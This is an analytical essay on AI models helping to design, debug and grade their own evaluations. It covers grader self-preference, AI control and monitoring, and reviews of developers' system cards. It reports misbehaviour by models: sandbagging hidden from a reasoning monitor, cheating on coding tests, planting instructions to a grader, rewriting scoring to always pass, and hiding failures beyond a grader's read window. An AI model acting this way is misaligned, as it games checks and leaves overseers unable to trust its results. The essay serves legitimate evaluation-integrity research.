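# Conflicts of interest when AI systems help design their own evaluations

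## Where a model can influence its own test

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Someone picks a property to measure, such as skill in chemistry or willingness to help with a cyberattack, gives the model a set of tasks and scores the results. Developers run evaluations throughout training and publish some of the results at release, usually in a document called a system card or model card. Customers and regulators rely on these results, as do the developer's staff when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

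People once did nearly all of this work. Language models now do much of it, and they often come from the same developer as the *target model*, the model under evaluation. The helper may be the target model itself, another model from the same family, or a predecessor that supplied the target's starting weights or some of its training data. Models connected in any of these ways are *related models*.

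### One evaluation, task by task

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new chat model gives sound first-aid advice. The test plan has to define "sound", which might include factual accuracy and whether the model refers people to a doctor when it should. The developer can ask a model to write this plan. If that model shares a blind spot with the model being tested, the plan probably won't test for it.

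The next step is to write the items, the individual questions or scenarios. A model can write thousands in an afternoon, but one related to the target may favor topics and phrasings that were common in the target's training data, which would make the test easier than the questions real people ask.

The developer also needs a standard for a good answer. This can be a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are each marked as met or not met, or a grader prompt, the instructions that a scoring model follows. If a related model drafts either one, it may describe the ideal answer as the kind its own family gives, including habits such as using bullet points and closing with advice to consult a professional. A *grader* (many papers say "judge") is a model that scores or ranks another model's answers. A related grader may score the target's answers higher than they deserve.

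Evaluation software sends items to the target model, supplies any tools, collects the answers and passes them on. Coding models can write and repair this software. If a model related to the target does the repairs, it may mistake the target's failures for bugs in the test and loosen the check. A model can also analyze the results, which includes deciding which runs to discard as broken, how to count refusals, and which earlier model to use for comparison. If that model is related to the target, it may accept the target's explanation for a failed run because it would have produced the same one. Finally, a model can draft the report, and it may describe a weakness it shares with the target more mildly than an outsider would.

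Some of these distortions are much easier to find than others. A second grader can mark saved transcripts again, but the data won't show that a question was never asked. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) similarly points out that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the test measures, with no gain in performance.

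A *conflict of interest* depends on someone's position, so an auditor who owns shares in a client has one even if every figure in the audit is right. Similarly, a model has a conflict of interest in an evaluation when it performs a task that can affect the score and its relation to the target gives some reason to expect its errors to favour one result. This definition doesn't require the model to have any wish, plan or self-awareness. The developer also has an ordinary commercial conflict. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, compare developers that evaluate their own products to companies that audit their own accounts. (Their organisation, Forum AI, builds independent evaluations, so it has a stake in the argument.) Accountants handle the problem with *separation of duties*, a rule that no single party may both produce and approve a piece of work.

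### Three grading formats

One first-aid item, for example, is a question from someone who has just spilled boiling water on their hand. The target model advises holding the hand under cool running water for twenty minutes, taking off any rings and covering the burn loosely with cling film.

In a *pairwise comparison*, the grader is given this answer and another, such as one that recommends ice and butter, and picks the better one. Here it should pick the target's. The picks over many items give a win rate. This format doesn't require an absolute scale, but the win rate depends on the opponent, and the grader may be comparing an answer from its own model family with a competitor's. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Evaluate a judge model* describes how to check such a grader by comparing its picks with human picks on the same pairs.

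With a *direct score*, the grader sees the answer alone and gives it a number. It might give 8 out of 10 because the answer omits when to see a doctor. Nothing defines what an 8 means, so the grader's general liking for the style can change the score without breaking the instructions.

A *rubric* for the same item might have four criteria: cool running water, a sufficient duration, removal of jewellery, and a statement of when to seek medical help. The answer meets three and scores 75%. A person can check each judgement quickly, but whoever wrote the rubric has already decided that removing jewellery counts as much as using cool running water.

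Rubrics also tend to favour length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adjusting for length reverses the order of two models on HealthBench, a benchmark of answers to health questions. OpenAI deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gives a corresponding bonus to shorter answers. The older model, GPT-5.5, leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment but trails it by 56.5 to 57.0 afterwards. The answers are the same in both comparisons, so the ranking depends on the size of the adjustment.

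### When a high score is a biased score

A grader that gives its own answers high marks may be right, since strong models tend to write good answers. Finding bias requires an independent measure of quality, called *reference labels*, which are judgments from people or results from executable checks.

Suppose a grader passes 70% of its own answers, while people pass 60% of the same answers. Some of that 10-point excess may be general leniency. If the grader also passes 54% of unrelated models' answers where people pass 50%, then 4 of the 10 points are leniency toward everyone and 6 are *self-preference*, the extra credit a grader gives its own answers over those of unrelated models. The same calculation for siblings and predecessors gives *family preference*. Both calculations assume that the two sets of answers are about equally hard to grade and that the human grades are good. But people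 also disagree with each other. When experts rated the neutrality of AI answers about the news for Goldfarb and colleagues, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

A related grader can arrive at a biased score by several routes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the simplest case, the grader favours text because a label in the prompt identifies the author, or because the grader can tell its own text from that of others, an ability called *self-recognition*. Removing the labels addresses only the first cause.

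Shared errors can distort grades even without favouritism. If grader and target both learned that butter soothes burns, the grader will mark that wrong answer right, even if the author's name is hidden. Adding a second grader helps only if it lacks the same error. Goldfarb and colleagues observe that two models may agree that a response is balanced when a domain expert would disagree with both. The problem can also arise when the grader and target are unrelated. OpenAI retired a test in which its models designed DNA sequences and BPNet, a specialised biology model, predicted how well proteins would bind to them. One reason was that it would become harder to tell real improvement in biology from imitation of BPNet's mistakes.

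A grader and its target may also share stylistic preferences. Much of what graders score has no single right answer, and a grader may reward the length, layout and degree of hedging that training also instilled in the target. The resulting grade contains nothing false, and reference labels help less here than with facts because human raters have tastes of their own.

In deliberate collusion, a grader would raise a score on purpose so that the target passes, or a target would plant a signal for a cooperative grader to find. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a related risk, that a capable but untrusted AI assistant "could subtly subvert development". Gemini 3 Pro solved only one of four tests of stealth, but more recent models are better at concealment. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge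 and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. It caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because the model was following instructions, and collusion would also require a second model to cooperate, this is evidence of ability but only weak evidence of inclination. The other three routes don't require this ability, so they probably explain most of the bias that researchers have measured so far.

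### Why developers use models anyway

The usual reasons for having a model grade test runs are cost and speed, and they are strong reasons at the scale of current tests. Before release, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and again with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a monitor rate each run for misaligned behaviour on a severity scale from 0 to 4. Human readers spending five minutes on each run would have needed about 9,000 hours. They could not have relied on a smaller sample, because severe misbehaviour was rare. Only 34 runs by Astra and 73 by Sol reached severity 3, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without approval. In a sample of 500 runs per model, the most likely number of such runs would have been zero for both models.

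Models are also used as graders because some answers are hard to mark. Few people can mark an answer in condensed matter theory, and those who can are expensive. But a model may not be able to mark it either. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders Should Cheat*, call this a paradox, since the grader is presumably weaker than the model it grades. They propose giving the grader privileged information that the target model doesn't see, such as a reference solution. A reference solution also protects against errors the two models share, because the grader no longer relies only on its own judgment.

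The idea of having models write the questions as well goes back at least to December 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which still uses Claude models to test Claude models. The team had language models write 154 datasets, some with a single instruction to produce yes-or-no questions and others through several rounds of generation and filtering. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels. These ratings are good evidence about the questions the models wrote, but they don't show what the models left out.

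### Practice at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Models related to GPT-6 Astra helped with most stages of the work. Attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote the prompts for a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training), and they were instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models therefore do worse on the test than Astra, which OpenAI acknowledges is expected. Astra would have some lead even if it were no more robust in general. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to produce training data, which guards against Astra having trained on the same attacks, but the prompts were still selected to beat the older models.

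In the replay of coding tasks, a language model simulated the tools that the coding agent would normally call. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models being tested, checked whether the simulation was realistic by trying to pick out the original run from pairs of one original and one simulated run. It chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same double role in a test of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. On a set of impossible coding tasks, it suspected its own honest runs of cheating because they contained temporary hacks that the model later removed. These mistakes lowered its result. This was only one environment, but it shows that a related grader does not always err in favour of its own model family.

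OpenAI also repaired a grader. The public scoring code for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws, could not reliably trace which source files caused a flaw, which capped scores. The company added an agent that audits the target's work and checks whether repairing those files defeats the attack, and it reported the change to the benchmark's maintainer. In this case, OpenAI also found a fault that could raise scores, contrary to the worry that developers find only those that lower them. A variable name in a protein-binding test contained the phrase "single_true", and some interim versions of the model inferred from it how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI retired the test.

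ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, limits the damage a biased grader can do. The model being tested must first retrieve a secret string that the software has freshly generated. A model grader then checks that the attack used the intended flaw. A lenient grader could accept an attack that did not use that flaw, but it could not turn a failed attack into a success.

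Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) uses both human and model grading. Independent experts marked the answers to the 2025 mathematics olympiad. Gemini marked the physics and chemistry olympiad answers against the official solutions, and independent experts then confirmed that Deep Think had reached gold-medal level. Their confirmation does not cover the exact scores or the margin over competing models.

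On CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter theory, Gemini graded all the models, and Google DeepMind mentions no expert check. Each model had eight attempts per problem and got credit if any one passed, which magnifies small differences in leniency. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of bad attempts, and the errors are independent, a model with eight bad attempts still gets credit 7.7% of the time. At 2%, it gets credit 14.9% of the time. One percentage point of extra leniency toward Gemini's answers would therefore raise its score by about seven points on problems that no model can solve, though it is unknown whether any such leniency exists.

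Safety evaluations also raise the question of who checks the automated tests. *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a Google DeepMind model card, reports that automated tests found a rise of 5.4 percentage points over the previous model in safety policy violations in languages other than English. Staff reviewed the flagged answers and judged them to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Such a review can identify false alarms, but not harmful answers that the tests missed. Specialist red teams from outside the development team, who attack the model by hand, may catch some of those. Google DeepMind also revises the automated tests from time to time and warns that scores are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The revisions may well improve the tests, but an outside reader comparing cards from several years can't tell whether better scores come from safer models or from *criteria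 drift*, a change over time in what an evaluation rewards.

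## Claude models that test Claude models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it disclosed in one paragraph of the model's *System Card* (2026) that the model had helped to maintain its own tests. Staff had used it extensively through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to debug the software that ran its evaluations, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure.

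Anthropic saw two dangers. A misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, could tamper with the infrastructure that measures its capabilities. And as models improve while schedules stay tight, staff may accept code changes they don't fully understand. The company judged the risk from Opus 4.6 to be small. It believes that models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. It adds that it is developing mitigations, but the paragraph doesn't cover what they are, which evaluations Opus 4.6 worked on, or who checked the fixes.

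### A partly circular reassurance

The second reason rests on evaluations of Opus 4.6, so it matters whether the model had repaired any of them. Anthropic's paragraph mentions infrastructure for measuring capabilities. Anthropic searched for misaligned goals separately, in the alignment assessment, and doesn't specify whether Opus 4.6 worked on that too. If it did, the finding that it had no hidden goals came from code that a model with hidden goals would have had a motive to change. If it worked only on the capability tests, the second reason doesn't depend on its repairs.

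Testers outside the company provided some independent evidence, but it was limited. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days testing an early snapshot and found no attempt to sabotage safety research. But when the institute showed the model one test conversation and one real one, the model picked out the test 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5. A model that can do this might behave well only when it is being tested. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because the model remarked so often on being tested.

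The first reason is less exposed to this conflict of interest because it concerns Anthropic's training methods in general. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 supports it with experience from earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model on purpose. But part of that experience comes from the same kind of assessment, in which still earlier Claude models did much of the work.

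Both reasons also apply only to deliberate tampering, not to well-meant repairs that make a test easier to pass. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 cheated in 50% of runs on coding problems that were impossible to solve as stated, and in 23% when instructed to report such problems and not work around them. It never cheated on another set, made up of hard problems for which earlier models had often hard-coded the expected answers. Debugging a failing evaluation before a deadline probably falls somewhere between these two situations. In tests on a graphical desktop, Opus 4.6 was also quicker than earlier models to act on its own initiative. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote one and sent it. Similar behavior could turn a failed evaluation into a passed one without any intent to deceive.

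Anthropic has some specific evidence about deliberate tampering. It asked Claude models to write a classifier, a prompt that makes a model flag certain text, in a scenario designed to make them dislike the classifier's purpose. This task is similar to writing a grader. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the classifier, while the older Opus 4.1 did so in 0.8% of runs, in one case by "setting an impossibly high bar" for a flag. Anthropic concedes that the scenario is contrived. It also replayed 9,000 past requests from its own programmers with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. These results support the company's view that Opus 4.6 did not deliberately tamper with its tests, but they provide little evidence about honest mistakes.

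### METR's review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, reviewed the Sabotage Risk Report in February and March 2026. Two of the report's four general claims repeat the two reasons Anthropic gave in the system card. A third is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the alignment assessment. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mostly agrees that Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and agrees that the assessment found no evidence of any. But METR is "uncertain" whether Opus 4.6 could have hidden such goals, so it doubts that the assessment was sensitive enough for the lack of evidence to be a strong sign that the goals are absent.

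METR's main worry is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic ran a few small tests in which Opus 4.6 monitored another copy of itself and had a chance to overlook bad behaviour. Opus 4.5 did most of the grading, and Anthropic saw nothing concerning. METR replies that a model can probably recognise such a set-up as artificial, so a good result is not very informative unless someone also studies how that recognition changes the model's behaviour.

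METR also lists misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. It found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. The misbehaviour was minor, but METR argues that if the assessment missed it, it may have missed other problems.

SHADE-Arena measures whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. In the private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of such concealment than reported. METR became slightly less concerned about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in the other experiments. According to the same correspondence, an automated scan of training tasks for any that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of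 the tasks, which staff then checked by hand.

METR recommends that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews, ideally with people verifying their judgements. This would reduce the risk that models collude or that a single system misses something. METR also advises Anthropic to monitor nearly all internal use of Claude Code, up from 10%, and to set aside some alignment tests that nobody may use to improve a model.

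METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible. It says it is more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, and no Claude model helped produce that evidence. METR was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto publication, and METR rephrased one minor point at Anthropic's request. After Anthropic revised its report in March, METR withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones, but kept its objection about evaluation awareness.

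### How the behavioural audit works

The largest part of the alignment assessment is the automated behavioural audit, in which Claude models both run the tests and grade them. Human researchers first write short descriptions of situations in which a model might misbehave. In one kind of scenario, the target model works for an organisation that is concealing serious harm, such as the contamination of a public water supply. The Opus 4.6 audit had about 770 descriptions, which Anthropic says came from many days of brainstorming by staff from different backgrounds.

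An investigator model then receives one description and turns it into a test. It writes the target's instructions, plays the user, invents tools and makes up their results. If a conversation is unproductive, the investigator can rewind and try another approach, so one investigation may contain dozens of conversations. A separate filter looks for needlessly unrealistic details. For Opus 4.6, the investigator was a version of Opus 4.5 without the usual safety training, since a normal Claude model might refuse to play a criminal.

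The same version of Opus 4.5 then scored each transcript on more than twenty traits, including deception of the user, excessive refusal and sabotage. Anthropic ran each description three times and averaged the scores for each trait. Opus 4.6 scored about the same as Opus 4.5 on misaligned behaviour overall.

People choose most of the situations, but a model writes nearly every word that the target sees, and a model assigns every score. At the end, researchers read some of the transcripts with the worst scores. This step matters because, as Anthropic points out, a model that helps with chemical weapons a quarter of the time could get the same average score as one that always helps to ruin a friend's birthday party. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic trained some models to sabotage the company and tested whether the audit would expose them. The audit exposed them, but only with human review,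 because the scores alone did not reliably distinguish them from models that were merely erratic.

Anthropic also changes the grading criteria with each generation of models. As with Google DeepMind's automated tests, this means scores from different system cards are not directly comparable. The changes do not affect comparisons within one card, because the company grades old and new models by the same criteria and with the same graders.

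In some parts of the audit, models choose the situations too. Anthropic ran two open-ended audits of Opus 4.6 in which twenty investigators worked in parallel, a model read their findings and proposed twenty new directions, and another twenty investigators pursued those. This loop ran about fifty times. The audit that looked for misalignment found that Opus 4.6 reliably refused plain requests for drug recipes but occasionally answered when the same request used molecular formulas or was written as an exam question. A list of scenarios written in advance could easily have missed that, but this kind of loop can only explore directions that Claude models think of.

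Some of the descriptions come from earlier failures. In its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced in April 2026, Anthropic included real coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or earlier versions of Mythos Preview had acted recklessly. As Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview acknowledges, a new model that is equally reckless in different situations would look safer than it is. The company expects the effect to be small and mainly to favour Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supplied none of the sessions. (It has a similar problem with a hallucination test whose items it filtered against Opus 4.6.)

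When a model writes the scenarios, the target may recognise them as tests, which is a separate problem from lenient grading. For Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, researchers showed the model transcripts from the audit and from real internal use and asked how likely each was to be a test. It easily told the fully simulated sessions from the real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that began with long stretches of real work. Anthropic suspects that language models leave subtle traces of style and plot in what they write, even when instructed to be realistic. The target may therefore behave better in tests written by a related model than it would in real use, and even a fair grader could not correct for that. Anthropic's experiments with the model's internal activity suggest that the effect on behaviour is moderate.

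### Auditing agents, Petri and Bloom

The evidence that Claude models can build a working test dates from July 2025, when Anthropic researchers described several auditing agents, models with tools that carry out parts of an alignment audit. One of these agents takes a description of a behaviour, such as constant flattery, and builds a test for it. The researchers checked the tests on models they had altered to show the behaviour and on unaltered versions, and the tests distinguished the two in 88% of runs.

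This is a good way to check a model-written evaluation because the researchers knew which models they had altered and didn't have to rely on a grader to identify them. But the agent was told which behaviour to look for. An audit before release has to find problems that nobody has described yet, and the 88% figure doesn't measure how well it does that.

Anthropic has also published tools that let others run such tests. Petri is an open version of the behavioural audit and has fewer scenarios. Bloom, released at the end of 2025, is closer to the evaluation-building agent because a user describes a behaviour and a model writes the scenarios.

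Anthropic also uses Petri to compare Claude with its competitors, and it chooses the graders more carefully there than in its internal audit. For the Opus 4.6 comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 served as investigators. Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each graded every transcript, and Anthropic averaged their scores. If the Claude grader were 0.6 points too lenient toward Claude models, the average would move by only 0.2. If the other two were equally lenient toward their own families, the three biases would roughly cancel in comparisons among those families, but models from other developers would be at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 scored at or near the top on the safety measures. Because the graders came from three companies, this is stronger evidence than the internal audit that Claude's good results aren't simply due to graders favoring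 their own family, though all three graders could still miss the same problems.

### Mythos Preview as its own grader

Until April 2026, Anthropic always used an earlier model as the investigator, partly to reduce the risk that a model would grade its own behaviour favourably. An added benefit was that any self-preference in the Opus 4.6 audit would have favoured the older model over the new one, because the grader, Opus 4.5, was one of the models being compared. The same was true of a separate test of coding behaviour, in which Opus 4.5 graded every transcript and still rated Opus 4.6 above itself on most traits.

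Anthropic changed the procedure for Mythos Preview. The new model was a far better investigator than its predecessors, drawing out more surprising behaviour in more realistic scenarios, so leaving it out would have weakened the test. The company therefore ran the audit twice, once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and grader and once with Mythos Preview in both roles, even when Mythos Preview was the target. Each run covered about 1,150 scenarios per target. In the second run, any self-preference would favour Mythos Preview.

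Anthropic reports no sign of self-favouring bias. The overall trends were the same in both runs, and there was no measure on which Mythos Preview did significantly worse than an older model in one run and significantly better in the other.

That last criterion detects only reversals. Suppose that, with Opus 4.6 as grader, Mythos Preview and an older model both score about 2.0 for deception, where lower is better. With Mythos Preview as grader, the older model stays at 2.0 and Mythos Preview drops to 1.6. The result would still pass, even though a tie has become a clear lead. The published scores are averages over both runs, so readers can't check for such shifts. The two runs also differed in both investigator and grader. A tougher investigator could have provoked more bad behaviour while a more lenient grader scored it less harshly, and the two effects would have partly cancelled. Anthropic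 could separate them by having each model grade the transcripts that the other has already produced.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic again used two models as both investigators and graders, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7, and applied the same criterion with the same result. This time neither model was the target. Using two models costs about twice as much as using one. It protects against the quirks of a single grader, but less well against errors common to all Claude models.

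### A test with false labels

Anthropic has also tested directly whether Claude models favour other Claude models when grading. It worries that a grader might recognise the target as itself or a closely related model and, "intentionally or accidentally", grade it leniently. The test first appeared in the Opus 4.6 system card, and Anthropic repeated it for Mythos Preview.

A weak model generated transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some of them, the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The grader reads a transcript and scores the safety of the agent's behaviour on a ten-point scale. The grader is told that the transcript came either from Claude or from another leading model. Neither label identifies the real author, a small "Haiku-class" model that is not among the graders. Bias is measured as the difference between the average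 scores under the two labels.

In this design, the text is the same under both labels, so a difference in scores can't reflect a difference in quality, and nobody has to establish the correct score. Anthropic ran four variants, which differed in whether the grader was reminded that it is Claude and whether it wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The table below combines Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8.

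| Grader | Extra leniency under the Claude label |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially with the reminder |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Measurable, especially with the reminder |
| Opus 4.5 | Under 0.2 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Under 0.2 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four variants, but less than in the two smaller 4.5 models |
| Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Under 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |
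| Opus 4.7 | Small but statistically significant, up to 0.4 points in one variant |
| Opus 4.8 | None measurable in any variant |

The larger models mostly show less bias than the smaller ones, but the bias hasn't declined steadily, since Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6. A good result for one model doesn't guarantee a good result for the next, so Anthropic is right to repeat the test. Opus 4.7's result also matters because a version of that model later graded half of the Opus 4.8 audit. Every model in that audit was a Claude model, so general leniency toward Claude would have lowered all the misbehaviour scores together. That would have left the ranking mostly intact but made the whole family look somewhat safer than it is.

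Anthropic calls these differences small on a ten-point scale, but they may be larger for transcripts that contain unacceptable actions. The averages also include transcripts without such actions, where a grader has little to be lenient about. If a quarter of the transcripts contained an unacceptable action, and all the leniency fell on those, an average difference of 0.2 points overall would mean an average of 0.8 points on that quarter. Separate averages for the two kinds of transcript would show whether the leniency is concentrated in this way.

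The labels also limit what the test can detect. In a real audit the grader may get no label, but it could still recognise the author from the text or share the author's stylistic preferences. Anthropic deliberately kept unprompted recognition out of the test to isolate the effect of the label. This was sensible, but it means the test doesn't measure bias that arises without a label. The academic experiments that let graders score their own text are a better guide to that bias.

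Using Haiku to write the transcripts may even hide some bias. Haiku is Anthropic's name for its smallest Claude models, so the transcripts presumably sound like Claude under both labels. If a grader recognises the style, it may disregard a label that attributes them to another company's model, and the gap between the labels will shrink.

This test can't detect blind spots that the grader and the target share. If both treat creating a missing file without asking as acceptable, the grader will give the same high safety score under either label, and the test will show no bias. Something similar may have happened with the overeager behaviour of Opus 4.6. Anthropic developed a dedicated test for it only after early users inside the company had noticed the problem. But the audit may instead have lacked a suitable scenario, which would be a gap in the test plan rather than a fault in the grader.

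There is little sign so far of deliberate collusion between a Claude model and its grader. The incidents Anthropic has caught look more like cheating. During internal use, an early version of Mythos Preview tried to manipulate a model grader that kept rejecting its code, by putting instructions to the grader in its submission. Anthropic counted fewer than ten such cases. In one run, Opus 4.8 had a grader that would not let it stop while tests appeared to be failing. It discovered that the grader read only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript, stopped writing the word "failed", and set out to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of view. A grader from another model family would have been just as vulnerable to this, though a program that ran the tests itself would not.

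### Claude as a reviewer of Anthropic's reports

Claude models also review material that people would otherwise have to read. Before each release, a model summarises several hundred thousand transcripts from the new model's training, then rates its own summaries for surprising or worrying behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 did this for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.6 did it for Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 did it for Opus 4.8. If the reviewing model leaves something out of a summary, its rating can't take that into account. For the two most recent models reviewed, several researchers also read summaries and related transcripts throughout training, which offers some protection.

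People usually check the cases that a model has flagged, as they did in a smaller review by Anthropic. The company wanted to know whether Mythos Preview had deliberately underperformed in tests of dangerous capabilities. Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher read all twenty that scored above a low threshold. Only one showed real signs of underperformance. In it, Mythos Preview had found the correct answers to a prediction task, used them, and then submitted a less accurate solution because a perfect one would look suspicious. In two others, it had altered the scoring system to always return a perfect score. The researcher also found two cases where Sonnet 4.6 seemed to have been misled by seeing only part of a long transcript. As in Google DeepMind's review of flagged answers, people corrected false alarms, but Anthropic doesn't report any check of the other transcripts for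 cases that Sonnet 4.6 missed.

In the most ambitious arrangement, Claude reviews Anthropic's own writing. Shortly before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section of the system card. The model could read many of the company's internal chat channels, including most of the discussion behind the assessment, and could send other agents to search them. Anthropic asked it to say whether the draft misrepresented anything important or left out serious concerns, and to write a short opinion for publication.

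Mythos Preview found the draft "broadly accurate and candid", with no false statements and no sign of bad-faith omission. During training, Opus 4.8 had sometimes speculated about how a grader would score it. Anthropic concluded that this had not affected the model's outward behaviour, but Mythos Preview objected that no evaluation tested specifically for *training-gaming*, behaviour aimed at satisfying the training process. It also recommended that the draft put more emphasis on a pattern in which Opus 4.8 stopped work early and presented this as a matter of principle, and it advised the staff to confirm that one claim about late training held for the version they were about to release. Anthropic published the opinion and agreed that better measurements of training-gaming would be desirable.

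These criticisms are substantive, and an outsider could hardly have made the second one without access to the internal discussion. The review helps check whether Anthropic reports what its staff believe, but it can't show whether the staff are right, because the model compares the draft with their discussion. Anthropic also wrote the instructions, chose which channels the model could read, and decided whether to publish the result. Access to past reviews also weakened the model's independence. In early attempts, it found its own review of the previous system card, for Opus 4.7, and produced a very similar text, so Anthropic had to tell it not to look at earlier reviews.

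Since then, the audit scores have improved while Anthropic's overall view of the risk has worsened. In July 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the behavioural audit. Yet in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Referring to its August 2026 Risk Report, it attributes this rating to its greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

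## Graders that compare their own answers with others'

Anthropic's label test did not settle whether a grader favours its own writing when nobody names the author. Academic researchers usually study this by asking a grader to choose between its own answer and another model's, with neither labelled. Early results suggested strong self-preference. Studies with better controls have since found other explanations for much of it, but not all.

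### Self-recognition as a possible cause

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise the same 2,000 news articles, 1,000 from each of two collections that come with human-written summaries. Each model was then shown its own summary alongside one by another model or a person. In one version of the task it picked the better summary, and in another it picked the one it had written. Models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary. When the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases and Llama 2 did so in 89%.

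All three models favoured their own summaries in these comparisons. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from the others with 73.5% accuracy, without any training for the task.

To test whether recognizing its own summaries makes a model prefer them, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further to pick out their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models were more than 90% accurate and preferred their own summaries more strongly than before. Across the fine-tuned versions, this preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

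Graders did not prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries to the original models' (the average preference was 0.46, where 0.5 is indifference), which is evidence against the explanation that the models recognised their summaries because those summaries were better. The researchers also fine-tuned models on unrelated comparisons, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels. These models fell on the same line, which suggests that the link doesn't depend on training for recognition specifically.

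But increased confidence could also explain this result. Both scores are probabilities that a model assigns to one of two options, and fine-tuning made the models more confident in their choices. If a model already leans toward its own summary in both tasks, extra confidence will raise both scores, even if neither causes the other. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial and acknowledge that it can't fully establish the cause.

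They also had no independent measure of which summaries were better, so their evidence that the preference was excessive is indirect. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a score of 70% against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 60% against GPT-4's, the total is more than 100%, so at least one of them must be overrating its own work. The real scores also added up to more than 100%, but this doesn't show which model overrated its summaries or why.

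### Predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a different cause. They suggested that graders favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it, and that a model finds its own text most predictable. The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*, which is low when a model would have given each successive word a high probability.

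The study used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. When people had preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 as grader chose the same answer in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 94.5%. When people had preferred the other model's answer, it chose the same answer in 118 of 278 cases, or 42.5%. The bias score is the difference between these two rates. GPT-4's score was 0.52, the highest of the eight graders. Three graders had negative scores, meaning they underrated their own answers.

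In one example, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 lists some, while GPT-4 first explains that it is a language model and can't see physical objects. The person preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer. Neither answer contains an error, so the disagreement is about style.

The bias score probably overstates favouritism. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. A grader that had only learned what kind of answer people usually like would also do well on the typical cases and badly on the exceptions, even if it ignored who wrote each answer.

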